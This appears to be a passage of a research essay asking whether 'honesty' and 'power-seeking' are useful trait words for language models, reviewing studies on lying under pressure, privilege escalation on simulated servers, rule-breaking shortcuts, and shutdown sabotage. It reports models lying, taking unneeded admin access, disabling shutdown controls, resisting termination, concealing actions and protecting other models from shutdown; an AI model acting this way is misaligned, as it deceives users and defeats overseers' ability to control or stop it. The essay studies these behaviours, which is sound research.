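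The persona direction is broad, yet adding it made Llama conceal more. Ying and colleagues' tentative conclusion that general directions are good for monitoring and specific ones for control is therefore too simple. Adding the persona direction also made the model talk like the deceptive characters, so it may have changed the model's manner and its honesty together.

### What the word adds

MASK allows a small test of compression because its cases cover six kinds of situation, such as inventing statistics, standing by an earlier falsehood and writing disinformation. Suppose a model lies in 20 of the 500 private cases. Describing the results with a single rate of lying takes about 126 bits. Using a separate rate for each kind of situation takes about 140 bits if the lies are spread evenly, but only 75 if all 20 are among the 62 disinformation cases. Ren and colleagues found that, averaged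 over their models, no kind of situation accounted for a disproportionate share of lies. This favours a single rate for *lying under pressure*, though the average could look the same if each model lied mainly in a different kind of situation.

A single rate is less suitable as a summary of everything developers call honesty. Anthropic reports MASK separately from tests of invented facts, false premises and made-up inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Mythos Preview 80.0% on false premises, well below its 95.4% on MASK. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't prove that they measure different traits. But someone who knew only the MASK score would have expected far fewer failures on false premises.

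The best evidence that the word "honesty" helps with prediction comes from comparing models' preferences with their conduct. Ren and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models with stronger honest preferences lied less on MASK, with a correlation of −0.52 or stronger, depending on how the researchers treated cases with no belief. The two measures look quite different, so "honest" seems to describe more than performance on a single test.

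The word "aligned" might predict the same lies as well as "honest" does. In the study of 37 behaviours, the general factor predicted strategic deception almost perfectly, and Ren and colleagues didn't check whether a preference for honesty predicts lying better than a preference for something else, such as kindness. Hartshorne and May measured several kinds of dishonesty in the same children, but none of these studies measures all four kinds in the same models, so we don't know whether an honesty score adds anything to its four parts.

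Asking a model to be honest has some effect. A system prompt telling the model to be honest and truthful raised the MASK scores of two small Llama models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Training them to move their activations towards an "honest" direction raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%. Two quite different methods based on the same word therefore reduced lying, but the studies did not test whether they also reduced omission or the hiding of errors. They may not, since Google's accidental penalty made a model less open about its shortcuts without making it cheat less.

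### A verdict for each use

These results rule out eliminating "honest" altogether. Directions based on honest and deceptive roles beat random groupings in Llama, and researchers can reduce lying by more than one method. The right verdict otherwise depends on what someone is using the word for:

| Use of "honest" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Reporting how often a model lies under pressure | Keep for that range, and report evasions separately |
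| Telling a model how to behave | Keep, since the instruction reduces lying |
| Detecting lies from activations | Split by kind of lie, and test on identical wording |
| Choosing what to steer or train | Split, and name the behaviour |
| Predicting all four kinds of dishonesty | Undecided between keeping the word, splitting it and absorbing it into "aligned" |

The undecided case matters most, because it is what people usually mean when they call a model honest. An easy first step would be to repeat Luikham's experiment using the fabrication direction to reduce omission and the omission direction to reduce fabrication. If each worked almost as well as the matching direction, the case for naming the two behaviours separately would be much weaker.

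The decisive experiment would extend the test of training on dishonest but harmless data to all four kinds of dishonesty, with a separate copy of each model trained on each kind. Researchers would then measure the other three kinds in each copy, a fifth kind that no copy had trained on, and undesirable behaviours unrelated to honesty, such as hostility. Suppose the trained behaviour rose by 50 points. If the other kinds of dishonesty rose by 20 points and hostility by 2, it would be reasonable to keep "honest" as the name of a general trait. If hostility also rose by 20, a broader word covering undesirable behaviour in general would be enough. If nothing else changed, developers would have to test for each kind of dishonesty separately.

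## Power-seeking put to the test

Power-seeking has no check as simple as the one for lying, where a researcher can ask the same question neutrally and compare the answers. Suppose a model that looks after a company's servers gives itself administrator rights. It may be seeking control for its own sake, it may be seeking the rights because they would help it finish a task, or it may have misread its instructions. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such incidents, points out that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same actions.

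### Wanting power and finding it useful

Power has intrinsic value for a model if power is itself a goal, and instrumental value if it is a means to another goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines instrumental value by comparing expected outcomes, including the costs of each option. By this standard, seeking power can be the best choice even when power has no intrinsic value for the system.

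For example, suppose a model has a 60% chance of finishing its task with its current access and a 90% chance with administrator rights. Finishing is worth 1 to the model, taking the rights has a cost c, and w is whatever value the model places on having them. Taking the rights is the better choice if

0.9 + w − c > 0.6

If c is 0.2, taking the rights is worthwhile even when w is zero, so taking them doesn't show that the model wants power for its own sake. But if the rights don't help with the task, the chance of finishing is 60% either way, and taking them is worthwhile only if w is greater than c. To detect an intrinsic desire for power, researchers therefore need to offer power that is useless for the task.

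### Extra access on a Linux server

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) define power-seeking as trying to gain resources, avoid oversight or resist termination when the task doesn't require it. They put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux server. In each run, a model received ten tasks in a single conversation. For example, it might be asked to create a user account that could only read certain logs. If the model also gave itself unrestricted administrator access, that would count as power-seeking.

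The instructions came in four versions: with a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, with a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, with both, and with neither. Each model did ten runs of each version, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge looked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and concealment. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4% of the total.

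The reviewers also agreed with the judge on every unflagged task they checked, so Azarm and colleagues assumed that all 2,749 unflagged tasks were harmless. If even 1% of them were not, the judge missed about 27 cases. The judge flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, but those cases were easy to recognise.

Power-seeking was more common in longer attempts, occurring in 1.0% of the tasks that models finished in five turns or fewer and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20. Azarm and colleagues use the number of turns as a measure of difficulty, and the association remained after they controlled for the task. But longer attempts also give models more opportunities to seek power. If every turn carried the same risk, a rate of 1.0% over four turns would become about 4.4% over 18, about half the observed rate.

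When the researchers analysed each model separately, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 showed a significant association. The researchers suggest that hallucination may explain the association in Gemini. The model could see the names of later tasks, and it sometimes started on one before receiving any instructions, guessing what the task involved. In one run, it finished a log summary and then installed software for a data-processing project that nobody had requested. The judge counted this as modifying the environment. Unassigned work also takes extra turns, so this behaviour may be part of the reason the attempts were long. Hiding the list of tasks would be a good test, because it should stop a confused model from working ahead but make little difference to one that is seeking more control.

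Specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, had no overall correlation with the number of turns (0.007, compared with 0.098 for power-seeking), though its rate rose from 1.9% in the shortest attempts to 5.0% in the longest. The difference between the correlations gives some reason to treat the two behaviours separately, but both correlations are very small.

We can also use the published averages to check roughly whether models that score high on one of the five kinds of power-seeking also score high on the others. Across the seven models, the ten correlations between pairs of kinds average about 0.07, compared with 0.54 for the 37 behaviours that Petrova and Burden studied. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had the highest score for self-preservation, because it went back to repair earlier tasks when its pass rate fell below 70%, but it never increased its own privileges or concealed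 anything. These results give no sign of a common tendency, but they can't rule one out, because there are only seven models, the rates are low, and the judge put each incident under only one heading, which may hide some overlap.

The definition also affects which model looks worst. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate of power-seeking, at 5.6%, while every other model was below 1.6%. Azarm and colleagues also sent some models a security alert, with the correct code, ordering them to abandon their task. Opus rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts to trick it. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for signed credentials, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely refused. The researchers scored refusals separately, as resistance to goal modification. If refusals had counted as resisting termination, Opus would probably have had the highest rate. But its refusals may show caution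 rather than a desire for control, since the alerts arrived as ordinary user messages.

### When extra access is useless

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closer to testing for an intrinsic desire for power. They gave ten models seven tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking credits from another team's budget and disabling the controls that would shut down a machine. Across eight conditions, the models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. The table shows seven of the conditions, with 210 attempts in each:

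| Condition | Attempts with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The same, with existential framing as well | 3 |
| Vague policy on the shortcut | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two conditions that permitted the shortcut give the most informative comparison. Models took it 17 times when it was useful and only once when it wasn't, which is what we would expect if they sought access mainly as a means to an end. A weak tendency to seek power for its own sake could still have gone unnoticed, because one case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, and the tendency might have been too weak to outweigh the effort of acting on it.

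Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points. But when that route is blocked, a shortcut is necessary to finish the task, so these 37 cases wouldn't count as power-seeking under the definition in *SysAdmin*. Two benchmarks for "power-seeking" can therefore classify the largest group of cases differently.

Unclear instructions can't explain all of these results. In 83 of the 86 cases, a review of the transcripts confirmed that the shortcut served the task. The model had tried the official route first in 74 of them, and in 69 it had opened the policy or another document that set the limits. When the official route left the models 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the missing credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. "Willing to break a rule to finish a task" describes this difference better than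 "power-seeking" does.

The behaviour was also concentrated in a few models and situations. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. By Doris's standard, this looks more like a local trait than a global one.

### Two measures averaged into one

The clearest attempt to measure both kinds of power-seeking in the same models is by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside effective human control and people can't easily regain it. The researchers score this risk as

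risk = misaligned motive × harmful capability × ability to evade monitoring

Power-seeking is one of five motives in the first term, and they measure it in two ways:

- Intrinsic preference: the model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions about power in situations where it has no obvious task to complete. The score is the share of answers that favour power.
- Instrumental pursuit: the model plans how to carry out a task while the pressure increases over several turns. Plans that involve gathering resources or strengthening the model raise the score, especially if they appear early.

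If the two scores agreed across the 13 models, that would support using one word for both. But Huang and colleagues average the scores and don't report them separately for each model, so we can't tell whether they agree.

There is some reason to expect the two measures to disagree. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) cites several studies in which models' stated values didn't match their actions. In one of these studies, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Even the instrumental score is based on the plans a model describes, so neither measure shows what the model would do with real access.

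The overall risk score did predict behaviour, with a correlation of 0.84 between the score and how often models took a dangerous action and escaped detection in 400 simulated cases. But the score combines 13 aspects, so this correlation doesn't show that power-seeking contributed to the prediction. Some of the simulations also encouraged the misconduct with instructions, such as to hide a copy of malware, so a model could fail them by being obedient.

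A training experiment casts a little more doubt on the word "power-seeking". Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B against self-preservation, sycophancy and a bias in favour of AI. They left out power-seeking and curiosity, on which the model already scored low. The failure rate fell from 32% to 25%, the same drop as when they trained against all five motives. Targeting power-seeking therefore brought no extra benefit, though there was little of it to remove, and only four of the 20 scenarios were designed around it. Separate results for those four would show whether training against the other motives also reduced power-seeking.

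### Self-preservation or unfinished work?

The dispute over shutdown resistance shows how a more detailed explanation can replace a trait word. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on maths problems. OpenAI's o3 did so frequently, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. A natural description of this behaviour is self-preservation, which researchers usually treat as a form of power-seeking.

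Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) tested another explanation. The models had been told to solve the problems, and a shutdown would prevent them from doing so. They might have resisted because they didn't know which instruction mattered more. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each of these conditions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and counted anything except immediately allowing the shutdown as resistance:

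| Condition | Allowed the shutdown |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the work is finished | 100% |

The models did not resist after they had finished their work, and they did not resist harder when they were about to be erased, although a desire to survive should produce both effects. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. In this environment, knowing whether the work was finished and which instruction had priority was enough to predict compliance, and calling the models "self-preserving" did not improve the prediction.

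The test with the wiped model is weaker than it looks, because the clear instructions had already raised compliance to 100% and might have overridden any mild preference for surviving. The threat would have been more informative in the condition with 84% compliance, where resistance still had room to increase. The last condition is better evidence, since Gemini complied every time without being told that shutdown had priority.

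Palisade found that its clarified instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried those instructions and found them less effective than its own. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks, so the remaining disagreement is about what that implies. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish a maths problem is already using the reasoning that makes power-seeking dangerous, and that explicit instructions merely outweigh it for now. Another replied that stopping a shutdown to finish one task is different from a general habit of self-preservation acquired in training, and that the experiment gave no evidence of such a habit.

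Later work mostly supports the task-based explanation. In *SysAdmin*, the threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks with the threat alone and 2.0% without it. The threat did make Opus return to its earlier tasks more often. The existential framing in *Instrumental Choices* made almost no difference.

Unfinished work doesn't explain some results. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) studied models' choices in a game where some options carried threats such as shutdown or deletion. If models avoided these threats only to protect their future scores, they should have stopped doing so in the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude models responded more strongly to the threats. These responses could be habits from training rather than a desire to survive.

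Models may also have motives other than a desire for power. Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human concern for others or avoiding what they see as harm to another agent.

The explanation that replaced "self-preservation" in the maths experiment was that the models tried to finish what they took to be their main task. This is also a description of behaviour, not a list of internal features. As Google DeepMind acknowledges, it does not make the behaviour harmless, because a model that disables a safety control by misunderstanding its instructions can still do serious damage.

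### Few studies of power-seeking features

Researchers have published very little on internal directions or features for power-seeking. Templeton and colleagues labelled some related features "treacherous turns" and "biding time / hiding strength", but these labels mostly summarise texts about such conduct. No study seems to have compared a direction for wanting power with one for gathering useful access, in the way that Baez and colleagues compared factual and opinion sycophancy.

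Such a study could compute a direction from each of Huang and colleagues' two measures and check whether steering with one direction changes the result on the other measure. It would also need cases where the model takes the same extra access by mistake, because otherwise the directions might only detect talk about permissions and passwords.

### A provisional case for splitting

By the standards for keeping, splitting or eliminating a trait word, the best verdict on "power-seeking" is to split it. One of the narrower descriptions already has some support:

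| Meaning of "power-seeking" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Breaking rules or taking extra access to finish a task | Keep for now, for situations in which this helps |
| Wanting power for its own sake | Undecided, with little evidence in favour |
| Any unrequested access or resistance to being stopped | Don't use as a trait word, because it includes mistakes and caution |

The evidence for the first meaning is that models' behaviour changed in the expected direction when the researchers made the shortcut useless or blocked the official route. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues separately tested a reminder of the policy, a limit stated in the prompt, and an approved way to report the obstacle. Each reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 attempts to 4. However, these measures changed the models' situation rather than the models themselves, and they worked better on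 one Gemini model than on the other.

The evidence doesn't justify dropping the word "power-seeking". Nobody has compared it with random groupings of behaviours, or trained a model to seek power in one way and checked whether it then seeks power in other ways. The studies may also be too small to detect a weak general tendency. Absorbing the word into "aligned" would be premature too, because self-preservation was the one behaviour that Petrova and Burden's general factor didn't help predict.

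This verdict is much less secure than the one on honesty, where successful interventions and a comparison with random groupings supported keeping the word for some purposes. The case for splitting "power-seeking" depends mainly on the difference between ends and means, and on a few experiments in which predictions based on the broad word were wrong.

Huang and colleagues could improve the evidence most quickly by publishing each model's two power-seeking scores separately. A strong correlation between the scores would be a reason to reconsider whether a single word can cover both. A weak correlation would be harder to interpret, because a study of 13 models can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.7 or more.
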